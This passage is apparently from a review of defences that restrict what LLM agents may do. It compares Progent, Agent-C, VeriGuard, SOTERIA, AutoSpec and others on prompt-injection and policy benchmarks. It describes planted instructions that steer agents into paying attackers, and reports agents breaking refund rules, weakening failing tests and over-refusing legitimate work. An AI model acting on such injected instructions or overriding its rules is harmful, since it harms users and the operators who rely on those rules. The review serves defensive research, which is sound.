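Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two common benchmarks for prompt injection. In AgentDojo, an agent works through simulated tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office administration. Some of the emails, web pages or files it reads contain planted instructions, such as an instruction to send money to an attacker. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten kinds of agent and uses five attack templates. Both benchmarks measure how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, as well as the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that end in the harmful action.

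ASB is much simpler than AgentDojo. Its tasks take one step each and give the agent three tools on average, compared with about 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *AgentDyn*).

The current version of Progent reports the following attack success rates, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the constraint writer.

| Benchmark | How the policy was made | Attack success rate |
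|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No policy | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | Model writes one policy and never updates it | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Model writes and updates the policy, with every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Model writes and updates the policy, and a person reviews the first version and every widening | 0% |
| ASB | No policy | 70.3% |
| ASB | Model writes and updates the policy, with every widening approved automatically | 3.9% |
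| ASB | People write the rules | 0% |

On AgentDojo, the first policy, written before the constraint writer had read any untrusted text, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. Updates reduced the rate further even though Progent accepted every update that widened the agent's permissions, presumably because narrowing the permissions removed more risk than widening them added. Refusing every widening made the agent slightly safer still, but could leave it without a tool it needed.

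Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained the agent's ability to complete tasks on both benchmarks. They also tried other models as the constraint writer on AgentDojo, and the attack success rate stayed below 5% with each. All the models they list date from 2024 or 2025.

In the AgentDojo tests, the researchers wrote rules that permanently allowed common tools that only read non-sensitive information, so the model mainly had to decide which changes the agent could make. The model had no such help in the ASB tests, where most of its failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues believe that a person would also struggle to identify these without knowing in advance which tools to trust. The people who wrote the rules that achieved 0% probably had that knowledge, so the result shows that Progent's language can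 express a sufficient policy, but not that an ordinary user could write one.

The 0% on AgentDojo also depends on the modelled reviewer, who has strong security awareness, would never give the agent unlimited use of a payment tool, and would reject any malicious address. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which suggests a light workload, but the permanent permission to use reading tools may have prevented some requests, and most AgentDojo tasks need few new permissions once work has begun.

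Shi and colleagues also left out two travel attacks that tried to steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls a hotel's listing could simply change the information in it, which would fool a person too. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of permissions, since the agent needs to be able to book hotels, but it means the 1.0% doesn't cover a kind of manipulation that a user might care about.

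Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) criticise the field in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* for testing such defences mostly on fixed sets of attacks, although Progent held up in their own small independent evaluation. They credit Shi and colleagues with having already tested Progent against attacks designed with its update process in mind, which raised the attack success rate only marginally.

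### Tasks that depend on other people's instructions

AgentDojo is a favourable test for policies that a model writes in advance. By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. It also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence can ignore all outside instructions with very little loss of usefulness.

Progent did much worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub software projects, and everyday errands. Each task requires the agent to change its plan and includes at least one outside instruction that the agent should follow, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, and the agent has about 33 tools.

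| Agent's model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 0.5% |

(The figures for completed tasks come from runs without an attack.)

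The low attack success rates are less impressive than they look, because an agent that can do almost nothing is also of little use to an attacker. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools to choose from. The mistakes accumulated over long tasks until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. Even one unnecessary constraint can end a whole task by blocking a single step.

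CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything else, completed no AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models. Progent's updates therefore seem to help, but not nearly enough. Li and colleagues cite the 2025 version of Progent, so the current version might perform differently.

Results from Ma and colleagues also suggest that the type of task matters. They found that Progent lowered the task completion rate on AgentDojo by at most 7 percentage points. However, when a request did not specify what action to take, Progent often permitted only tools that read information. This stops a planted instruction from changing anything, but also stops the agent from carrying out a genuine to-do list.

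A person who approved every justified widening of the policy could probably recover some of the tasks Progent lost on AgentDyn. But each of those tasks requires a change of plan, so approval requests would probably be much more frequent than on AgentDojo. The person would also have to judge instructions from web pages and emails, which the user had hoped to leave to the agent.

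## Translating policy documents into checks that software can run

Conseca and Progent write a policy for one task at a time. Companies also have permanent rules, usually written down in refund policies, access rules and design documents. If a model translates such a document into checks once, people can review the checks before any agent starts work, and ordinary code can apply them to every task.

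### One refund rule, from sentence to check

τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, gives its retail agent a policy document. One of the rules is that a refund "must either go to the original payment method, or an existing gift card". Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested this rule with a simulated customer who had paid by credit card and demanded a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the rule in its prompt but tried to send the money to PayPal anyway.

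Code could block that refund, but someone must first turn the sentence into a check. This takes four steps, each requiring a choice that the sentence leaves open. The last column shows the choices Kamath and colleagues made.

| Step | What the sentence leaves open | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction: find the rule and decide when it applies | Does it cover cancelled orders as well as returned ones? | The check applies to the tool for returns |
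| Formalisation: restate the rule in logic | Which method is "original" if the customer has changed it? | The last one recorded on the order |
| Grounding: tie the terms to data and tool arguments | What shows that a gift card is "existing"? | The payment ID contains the text "gift_card" |
| Run-time check: test each call | What happens after a refusal? | The agent's model must generate a different call |

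Even extraction takes judgment, because policy documents contain more than rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines the 120 sentences in the policies of τ²-Bench, a later version of the benchmark, and classes only 51 as requirements that an agent could meet through its own behaviour. Most of the others, such as a sentence explaining that a user's profile contains an email address, would make poor checks.

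The finished refund check is short:

payment_method_same(order_id, payment) or contains(payment, "gift_card")

Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but it differs from the sentence in two ways. The first function compares the refund's destination with the last payment method on the order, which the retail agent can change before the order ships. The second looks only for a piece of text, so it could accept a gift card that doesn't exist or doesn't belong to the customer, although the return tool may reject an invalid card itself.

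Both choices are reasonable readings for most orders. They are hard to notice once in code, because the check gives a definite answer in every case.

### A rule tree for a judging model

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) starts from the documents developers write when designing an application. A model finds the sentences that state security rules and sorts them into four groups: permitted inputs, forbidden inputs, permitted outputs and forbidden outputs. Another model checks each rule and its group. The system then attaches examples from the documents, producing a tree of rules linked to their sources.

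Software turns the tree into two prompts, one for judging the agent's inputs and one for judging its outputs. Each prompt lists the rules with examples of compliance and violation. Security engineers can approve the prompts, reject them or ask for changes. Once the system is running, a language model uses the relevant prompt to check whether an input or output follows the rules. Ordinary code then allows it, blocks it or raises an alert.

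A model therefore enforces the rules, as with a written constitution. For the refund rule, the prompt could keep the original sentence and leave the judging model to interpret "existing". This avoids a crude test for the text "gift_card", but the model's interpretation might vary from case to case.

Kholkar and Ahuja tested the method on two applications that a company was already using, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre, where staff monitor for cyberattacks. The table shows each model's recall against reference policies that security engineers wrote by hand.

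| Model | Human resources | Security operations |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 53.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 405B | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 2.8% |

Even the best model missed almost half of the rules for one application and four-fifths for the other. It also scored zero at identifying forbidden inputs for both. The model that checks the extracted rules can't fix this, because it receives only the rules that the first model extracted. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may find more. But the documents are confidential, so other researchers can't repeat the test on them.

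The engineers asked for changes to both sets of prompts, and the company deployed the prompts after what Kholkar and Ahuja call minimal changes. So many rules were missing from the extraction that small edits may not have restored them all.

A separate test of the judging step used 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application. GPT-4o classified 73% of inputs and 71% of outputs correctly for human resources, and 70% and 68% for security operations. Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model, scored between 32% and 42%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

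Kholkar and Ahuja argue that GPT-4o is accurate enough for a first line of defence because the system blocks a high percentage of bad inputs. But accuracy doesn't measure that percentage, because it counts both harmful inputs that the judge let through and harmless ones that it blocked as errors. All of these scores come from prompts that a model drafted and people edited, so they don't measure how well an unedited translation would work.

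### Enforcing the order of calls during generation

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, needs a more exact translation. Its inputs are a list of tools, functions for looking up data such as an order's owner, and rules in a small formal language. The language resembles linear temporal logic, but its rules can also refer to the arguments and results of tool calls. Its most useful predicate is Before. For example, "identify the customer before opening an order" becomes, in simplified form:

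for every time t: if the agent opens an order at t, then at some earlier time t′ it identified the customer who owns that order

The last few words are important. Without them, an agent that had identified one customer could open another customer's order.

Agent-C keeps a record of the calls the agent has made and their results. When the agent's model generates a new call, a logic solver checks whether three things can all be true together:

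the record so far + the proposed call + the rules

If they can, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can restart generation from the point where the call began. Commercial providers don't expose the necessary probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. After a set number of failures, it records an error and lets the agent continue.

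Some rules require a follow-up action, such as closing a file after opening it. The solver lets the agent open the file because a later call could still satisfy the rule. If the agent tries to finish without closing it, the run ends in an error.

Kamath and colleagues proved that every call Agent-C permits keeps the record consistent with the rules. They tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, using rules they wrote themselves. The table gives the share of runs that followed the policy and the share that followed it and completed the task.

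| Model and domain | Followed policy, no enforcement | Followed policy, Agent-C | Completed within policy, no enforcement | Completed within policy, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

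They also wrote 17 hostile scenarios for each domain, such as a customer trying to cancel someone else's order. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 29.4% of the retail scenarios. With Agent-C, no model did so in any scenario. The checks made ordinary tasks take 44% longer on average with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B than with no enforcement.

Because people translated the policy, the scores of 100% test the enforcement and not the translation.

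In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from the retail policy. It received a complete worked example for the cancellation tool and descriptions of the human-built lookup functions. With these rules, agents running the small model Qwen3-8B followed the policy in every run and completed 42.11% of tasks, the same scores as with the human-written rules. Kamath and colleagues conclude that models can write specifications for people who don't know the formal language.

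The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because Kamath and colleagues tested the model-written rules only on ordinary retail tasks and not on the hostile ones. This seems to matter for at least one of the published rules. The human-written rule for opening a customer's profile requires the agent to have identified that same customer, while the model-written version, as printed, requires only that the agent has identified someone. Kamath and colleagues describe both versions as correct. But under the model-written rule, a caller could prove their own identity and then get another person's profile, unless a different rule or the tool itself prevented it. A test with ordinary customers wouldn't expose the difference, because they ask about their own accounts.

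The model also added six checks on other actions, such as requiring the agent to view the profile before cancelling an order. It joined them with "or", and each check is automatically true if the agent never takes the action it covers. An agent that skips even one of the six actions therefore satisfies the whole group. The extra length adds almost no protection, although it makes the model-written rule look stricter than the much shorter human one.

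### Proving that generated code fits a generated specification

GuardAgent, a baseline in several later papers, has a model translate safety rules into code that calls functions people have defined in advance. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for those functions and adds a mathematical proof.

VeriGuard's inputs are a security request in English and a description of the agent, including its task and the data it handles. A model writes a Python function that decides whether to allow an action. It separately writes constraints on that function, which say what must be true before the function runs and what must be true of its answer. The system then improves both in three stages:

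- A model looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading itself.
- A model writes test cases, and the system revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
- Nagini, a program verifier, tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model for another attempt.

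In standard notation, the verifier tries to prove

{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if the conditions C_pre hold when the function p starts, the conditions C_post will hold when it finishes. For the refund rule, p might return "allow" when the destination is the original payment method or one of the customer's gift cards. C_post would state that whenever the answer is "allow", the destination is one of those. (This example is invented.) The proof would rule out a coding error such as checking the wrong list of gift cards. If the model took "original" to mean the last payment method in both the function and the constraints, the proof would still succeed.

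Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the verification is sound only if a person confirms that the generated constraints reflect the user's intent.

The proof also doesn't cover the values the function receives. Before each action, another model call reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. In an example from VeriGuard's own prompt, the text asks the agent to email one person by address and another by name alone, but the extracted list contains an address for each. If a rule lets the agent email only company addresses, the code would be checking an address the model had guessed.

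The main results come from Agent Security Bench, the collection of prompt-injection attacks also used to test Progent. VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate to zero with all four models tested. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 51.9% without a defence. A simpler baseline, which asked a language model directly whether each action broke the policy, also reduced it to zero, but the amount of work the agent finished differed between the two defences.

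| Agent's model | Tasks completed, model judges directly | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 85.1% |

The proof may have contributed little to this gain. When VeriGuard only blocked bad actions, the agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 38.1% of tasks, slightly fewer than with the direct judge. The figure rose to 63.3% when VeriGuard also gave the agent feedback naming the policy it had violated and prompted it for a new plan. The direct judge might have done better with the same feedback.

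In tests of the separate stages, generating the function cut the average attack success rate from 53.5% to 9.97%, and the next stages brought it to zero before the verifier ran. Formal verification therefore couldn't lower the rate further on this benchmark, though it might still catch errors that these attacks don't trigger.

Two access-control benchmarks test translation better, because their correct answers don't depend on VeriGuard's own constraints. EICU-AC has rules about which hospital staff may see which patient data, and Mind2Web-SC has rules about which users may perform which actions on websites. Precision and recall here describe blocked actions, not the rules themselves.

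| System and model | EICU-AC accuracy | Mind2Web-SC accuracy | Mind2Web-SC precision | Mind2Web-SC recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded rules | 81.0% | 77.5% | 95.1% | 58.0% |
| GuardAgent, GPT-4 | 98.7% | 90.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| VeriGuard, GPT-4o | 100% | 95.1% | 91.3% | 99.0% |
| VeriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97.2% | 95.0% | 99.0% |

(Miculicich and colleagues took the first two rows from an earlier paper.)

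On Mind2Web-SC, GuardAgent blocked nothing that it should have allowed but missed a fifth of the violations. VeriGuard missed about 1% and blocked some legitimate actions. All of VeriGuard's scores come from model-written specifications, so they are the strongest evidence here that a model can translate rules well. But the benchmark's rules are short and concern a user's permissions, whereas a long refund policy has more exceptions and more terms to interpret.

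### Comparing repeated translations at Amazon

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks as part of Bedrock, its platform for building AI applications. A customer uploads a policy document, and a model translates it into variables and logical rules. The variables have English descriptions, such as "whether the refund goes to a gift card", which the customer can edit.

The service applies these rules to text written by a model. If a chatbot tells a customer that a PayPal refund is allowed, language models translate the statement into the policy's variables, and a solver checks it against the rules. According to Amazon's documentation, the service makes several translations and compares them. If too few agree, it reports that the statement is ambiguous instead of giving a verdict. The chatbot's operator sets the required level of agreement.

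Two translations can look different and mean the same thing, so comparing their text would be too strict. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, an Amazon research paper, describes a system that compares their meaning instead. A solver looks for a case in which one formula is true and the other is false. If no such case can exist, the formulas are equivalent. The paper reports soundness above 99%, meaning the system almost never declared a statement valid when it wasn't. That figure doesn't count valid statements that the system failed to confirm.

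Agreement between translations is good evidence against random slips, such as a dropped "not". It is weaker evidence when the policy sentence itself is misleading, because every translation may misread it in the same way. It also can't restore a rule that is missing from the policy, since each translation uses the same set of variables and rules.

For tool calls, Amazon offers a separate product, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. A developer describes a rule in English, and a model writes it in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for permissions. Amazon's software also checks for rules that are too broad, too narrow or impossible to satisfy. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against the Cedar rules. The gateway is well suited to enforcing a limit on refund size, since the amount is usually an argument of the call. To enforce the rule about the original payment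 method, a developer would also have to supply the order's payment history, which isn't in the call.

### How much of a policy simple code can enforce

Hong and colleagues asked how many of an agent's rules could be enforced by code if translated correctly. Most of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks they reviewed contained little to translate: 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "unsafe" requests, without defining the term.

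They then studied three sets of detailed rules: τ²-Bench's customer-service policies, CAR-bench's policy for a voice assistant in a car, and a policy for an assistant that handles medical records. They judged by hand which requirements code could enforce, and wrote the code for those.

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) |
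| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple measures were enough for 88 of the 93 requirements. Most often, this meant checking a tool's arguments before running it, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the user who wants to cancel it. Others included a fixed confirmation screen or a standard message. The remaining five requirements, all in the medical policy, needed temporal logic or a method for tracking where information goes.

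These are benchmark policies, not a sample of what companies use. Language models wrote the medical policy because Hong and colleagues couldn't find a suitable existing one. For the other two policies, the enforceable share is 59 of 69, or 86%.

The remaining requirements concern tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation, and terms that take common sense to interpret. One τ²-Bench rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, but code can't reliably recognise every way of asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tools until the user replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule, but it changes the policy slightly, because a customer who asks for "some money back" would get nothing. A company has to decide whether reliable enforcement is worth missing some valid requests.

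When the enforceable rules were only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing them in code eliminated these violations, and task completion stayed the same or improved. One possible explanation, from Hong and colleagues, is that a blocked call gives the agent a clear error and a chance to try something else.

Hong and colleagues recommend writing rules of this kind once for an agent with a narrow job. They object to having a model write a new policy for each task because this brings back the unreliability that the rules were meant to remove. This is a fair criticism of Conseca and Progent for narrow agents, but it is less useful for a general-purpose assistant because, as Hong and colleagues point out, no one can list its rules in advance.

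### What enforcement does to task success

Blocking a bad tool call doesn't tell an agent how to finish the job. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent write a plan before it uses any tools. The plan is a small program with branches, such as "cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, otherwise refuse". A verifier called Dafny checks that every branch follows the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. If the check fails, the agent's model gets an explanation and up to eight more attempts.

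While the agent works, a separate monitor checks each call against the rules, since the agent may depart from its plan. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look at the remaining steps of the plan to find another way to continue.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, which involves long jobs with files and documents. Each cell below gives three percentages: tasks completed without enforcement, tasks completed without enforcement and with no violations, and tasks completed with Soteria.

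| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 / 34.0 / 60.0 | 27.2 / 20.2 / 35.1 | 11.6 / 2.3 / 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 / 28.0 / 62.0 | 37.7 / 34.2 / 45.6 | 14.0 / 2.3 / 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 / 30.0 / 70.0 | 38.6 / 31.6 / 56.1 | 16.3 / 4.7 / 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 / 52.0 / 88.0 | 53.5 / 46.5 / 90.4 | 30.2 / 11.6 / 18.6 |

Soteria produced no violations in any of these tests and always scored above the middle figure. On the customer-service tasks, agents finished more work with the rules enforced than without them. On Toolathlon, both Claude models finished fewer tasks with Soteria than without enforcement. Soteria would still benefit a company there if it couldn't tolerate violations, but not if it cared only about finished work.

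The plans seem to account for much of the improvement on customer service. Without enforcement, Claude Opus 4.6 often collected all the information it needed for a retail order and then passed the customer to a human. A plan specified which change to make. Enforcement without a plan was less reliable. AgentSpec, which checks calls against fixed rules, raised GPT-5.4-mini's total airline completions from 48% to 60% but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's total retail completions from 53.5% to 44.7%.

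The size of the advantage is uncertain. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Soteria also cost more on customer-service tasks, because the agent makes a new plan after each message. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost an average of $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without enforcement.

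A model drafted Soteria's rules, and He and colleagues then went through each policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark. They also corrected mistaken rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The final scores therefore show how well enforcement works with carefully repaired rules, but provide little evidence about the quality of the first drafts.

Even the repaired rules may have gaps. The published rule on airline cancellations allows any insured passenger who hasn't flown yet to cancel. A sample plan in the same paper allows an insured passenger to cancel only for health or weather reasons. If the sample plan reflects the airline's policy, the monitor would miss a violation when an insured passenger cancels because of a change of mind.

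### Is the translation one unvalidated call?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that such systems usually translate English into a formal policy with a single model call and do not validate the result.

The charge applies fairly well to Agent-C's experiment with model-written rules, but not to its main results, which used human-written rules. In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from a prompt, and the only reported test of them used cooperative customers.

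The other systems add steps beyond a single model call, but none of these steps compares the complete set of rules with the source document. Policy-as-Prompt has a second model confirm each rule, which can catch a misreading but not an omission. VeriGuard's tests and proofs compare generated code with other generated material. Its question to the user can catch a misunderstanding, but in automatic mode a model answers that question instead. Amazon's system translates each statement repeatedly, which catches differences in how models interpret it.

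He and colleagues made that comparison by hand and still found errors later when they looked at what the agents had done. This supports the objection's main point, but not its claim about a single call. The developers who validated most thoroughly found that both the first translation and the first round of corrections needed repair.

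## Revising the rules from recorded failures

A record of what an agent did can expose a mistake that nobody noticed when reading the rule, as with Soteria. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use such records to revise rules automatically. ASIMOV's auto-amend program also revises rules when they lead to bad results, but it uses hypothetical cases generated by a model.

### AutoSpec's loop

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with expert-written safety rules and a set of records. Each record lists an agent's actions on one task and has a single label, "safe" or "unsafe", for the whole task. The rules combine yes-or-no tests, such as whether a command destroys files or a file is temporary. If any action in a record matches a rule, AutoSpec counts the whole record as blocked.

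The program repeats four steps:

1. Run the current rules on all the labelled records.
2. Collect the safe records that the rules block and the unsafe ones they miss.
3. Propose edits. A logic solver looks for the smallest combination of tests that separates the missed unsafe records from the wrongly blocked safe ones. Software uses the answer to add or remove a condition, add an exception, or add a new rule.
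4. Score each edited version on the labelled records, and keep the best one if it beats the current rules.

The main score is F1, with precision and recall calculated for blocked records, not for the rules themselves.

AutoSpec does not use a foundation model to propose its edits, but the same loop could revise rules that a model had written. A later system uses a language model for the third step.

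### One edit to a rule against deleting files

One of Ma and colleagues' examples starts with a rule that blocks every destructive command. Suppose there are ten unsafe records and ten safe ones (these numbers are invented). In eight of the unsafe records, ordinary commands delete important files. In the other two, a folder is erased with a Python function, `shutil.rmtree`, which the test for destructive commands doesn't detect. Four of the safe records involve deleting temporary files.

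| Rule | Safe records blocked | Unsafe records missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive command | 4 | 2 | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |
| Destructive command and not a temporary file | 0 | 2 | 100% | 80% | 0.89 |
| The rule above, or any use of `shutil.rmtree` | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The exception removes the false alarms, and the extra branch catches the missed deletions. But the final rule also blocks an agent from clearing a temporary folder with `shutil.rmtree`, because the exception applies only to the first branch. The rule still gets a perfect score because none of the 20 records contains that case. If someone labelled such a case, the loop could add another exception.

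F1 also counts a missed disaster the same as a missed minor harm. An edit that allowed three of the four harmless deletions the original rule blocked, but also let through one additional dangerous deletion, would raise the score from 0.73 to 0.78.

### How AutoSpec performed

Ma and colleagues used 191 records of agents running code and 100 of simulated household robots. They took the 91 unsafe code records from the RedCode-Exec benchmark, and GPT-5.1-Codex generated the 100 safe code records. The starting rules came from AgentSpec, the rule-based guard that several earlier comparisons used as a baseline.

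| Method | Code, F1 | Code, wrongly blocked / missed | Robots, F1 | Robots, wrongly blocked / missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written AgentSpec rules | 0.698 | 31 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| Language model classifying records | 0.813 | 0 / 12 | 0.881 | 9 / 4 |
| Random edits | 0.692 | 32 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| AutoSpec without the logic solver | 0.480 | 0 / 26 | 0.667 | 0 / 26 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 2 / 0 | 0.933 | 4 / 3 |

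The expert rules were too strict for code and too loose for robots, and AutoSpec corrected both problems. However, these figures are a poor guide to how the rules would perform on new cases. Ma and colleagues describe them as results on held-out records, but the robot counts include all 52 unsafe records in the data set. The code figures imply a total of 38 unsafe records for the expert rules but 48 for AutoSpec. Both of AutoSpec's F1 scores are also identical to its scores on the records it learned from.

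In a separate, clearer experiment, AutoSpec learned from a random 70% of the records and was tested on the other 30%. It scored 0.957 on code, where it raised no false alarms and missed about one in twelve unsafe records. It scored 0.842 on robots, where one in five of the records it blocked was safe and it missed one in nine of the unsafe ones. The language-model classifier had scored 0.881 on the full robot set when given only five examples of each kind, so AutoSpec may not be more accurate than the classifier for robots.

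Even this experiment mostly tested new examples of familiar dangers. The unsafe code records came from 25 categories, with at most four from each, so a random split would put examples of nearly every category in both sets. The safe code records may also have been easy to classify, because the prompts for GPT-5.1-Codex asked for operations that avoided triggering the security tests AutoSpec uses to build its rules.

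### Rules that a model wrote from examples

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a check and a response. For example, a rule with the trigger "transfer" checks whether the recipient of a bank transfer is outside the family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. Other rules may stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have the agent's model reconsider.

OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, also wrote rules. For code, it wrote 25 rules from 75 of 750 risky scenarios, and these caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining scenarios. For autonomous driving, where o1 was given no examples, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

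The robot results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, but they also describe the 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped. That share would be recall, which contradicts the 70.96% figure.

Some of o1's rules were too narrow. If the examples named particular configuration files, a rule might protect only those files. Others were too broad. A guideline about pouring liquids safely became a ban on all pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a plant. AutoSpec could in principle fix both kinds of mistake by editing the rules, but Ma and colleagues didn't test it on model-written rules.

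### Looking for failures before deployment

*AgentGuard* (Chen and Cong, 2025) tests for failures instead of waiting for them to occur. It asks the agent's own model to think of sequences of tool calls that would be dangerous together, write test code for each sequence, and run it in a controlled environment. If the harm occurs, the model proposes constraints for SELinux, a Linux security system that limits what programs may access, and reruns the test to see whether they prevent the harm.

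The prototype came from a hackathon and used GPT-4o in a coding agent called Aider. GPT-4o at first refused to look for dangerous sequences, and later suggested some that relied on tools the agent didn't have. Better prompts mostly fixed these problems, and the test code it wrote usually ran without errors. The constraints it wrote were much less successful. GPT-4o often wrote rules about file labels such as "sensitive" without correctly creating the labels or attaching them to files. Chen and Cong could apply and validate only "a very few" of the many rules it generated, and they give no exact count.

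Repeating the dangerous test also can't detect an unnecessary constraint, such as a rule that stops the agent from opening any file. The test would need to include ordinary tasks as well.

*AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026), unrelated to the other system of that name, condensed 461 records of coding-agent failures into 15 rules, such as not weakening a failing test unless the task calls for it. On 100 held-out tasks, each run three times, the rules reduced the share of runs in which Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved abnormally from 69.0% to 26.7%. Successful completion rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

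Based on these percentages, at least 38% of runs with the rules were neither abnormal nor successful, compared with at least 9% without them. This fits Dai and Wang's conclusion that excessive refusal is the main limitation. The rules are only instructions in the agent's context, so no separate mechanism blocks an action that breaks them.

### Letting language models revise the checks

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that revises its safety checks while the agent works. One language model retrieves checks from earlier, similar actions and can add, merge or rewrite them. A second model carries out the checks and deletes any that seem redundant or wrong. If the agent is about to rename a folder, for example, a check might look for an existing folder with the new name, which the agent could otherwise overwrite.

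With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AGrail allowed 95.6% of normal actions on a benchmark of operating-system tasks and blocked all the prompt-injection attacks. It missed one of the 20 attacks (5%) in which a harmless-looking action was dangerous because of the surrounding files.

Another experiment used Mind2Web-SC, the benchmark of website permissions, to measure what the stored checks contributed.

| Model and test | Accuracy, no stored checks | Accuracy, stored checks frozen | Accuracy, checks still changing |
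|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, familiar kinds of website | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new kinds of website | 89.7% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, familiar kinds of website | 67.9% | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, new kinds of website | 65.9% | 68.0% | 77.8% |

The stored checks helped even on unfamiliar websites, but GPT-4o-mini gained much more when it could keep revising them. No one labels the actions during this process. If the second model wrongly decides that a useful check is redundant, it deletes the check without outside correction.

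*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, October 2026) uses the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to propose changes to formal rules after each batch of labelled actions. Software rejects any version in which two rules give opposite results for the same action, then looks among the remaining versions for one that fixes failures without breaking decisions that used to be correct.

On a stream of tasks from three benchmarks, VEPA reached an F1 score of about 0.86, compared with 0.78 for AGrail. Without the software checks, VEPA's score fell by 0.13, so evidently many of the model's proposed edits were unsafe to accept as written. Another language model first converts each action into a standard form, and the software can't correct that model's mistakes.

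### Learning the legal moves of a game

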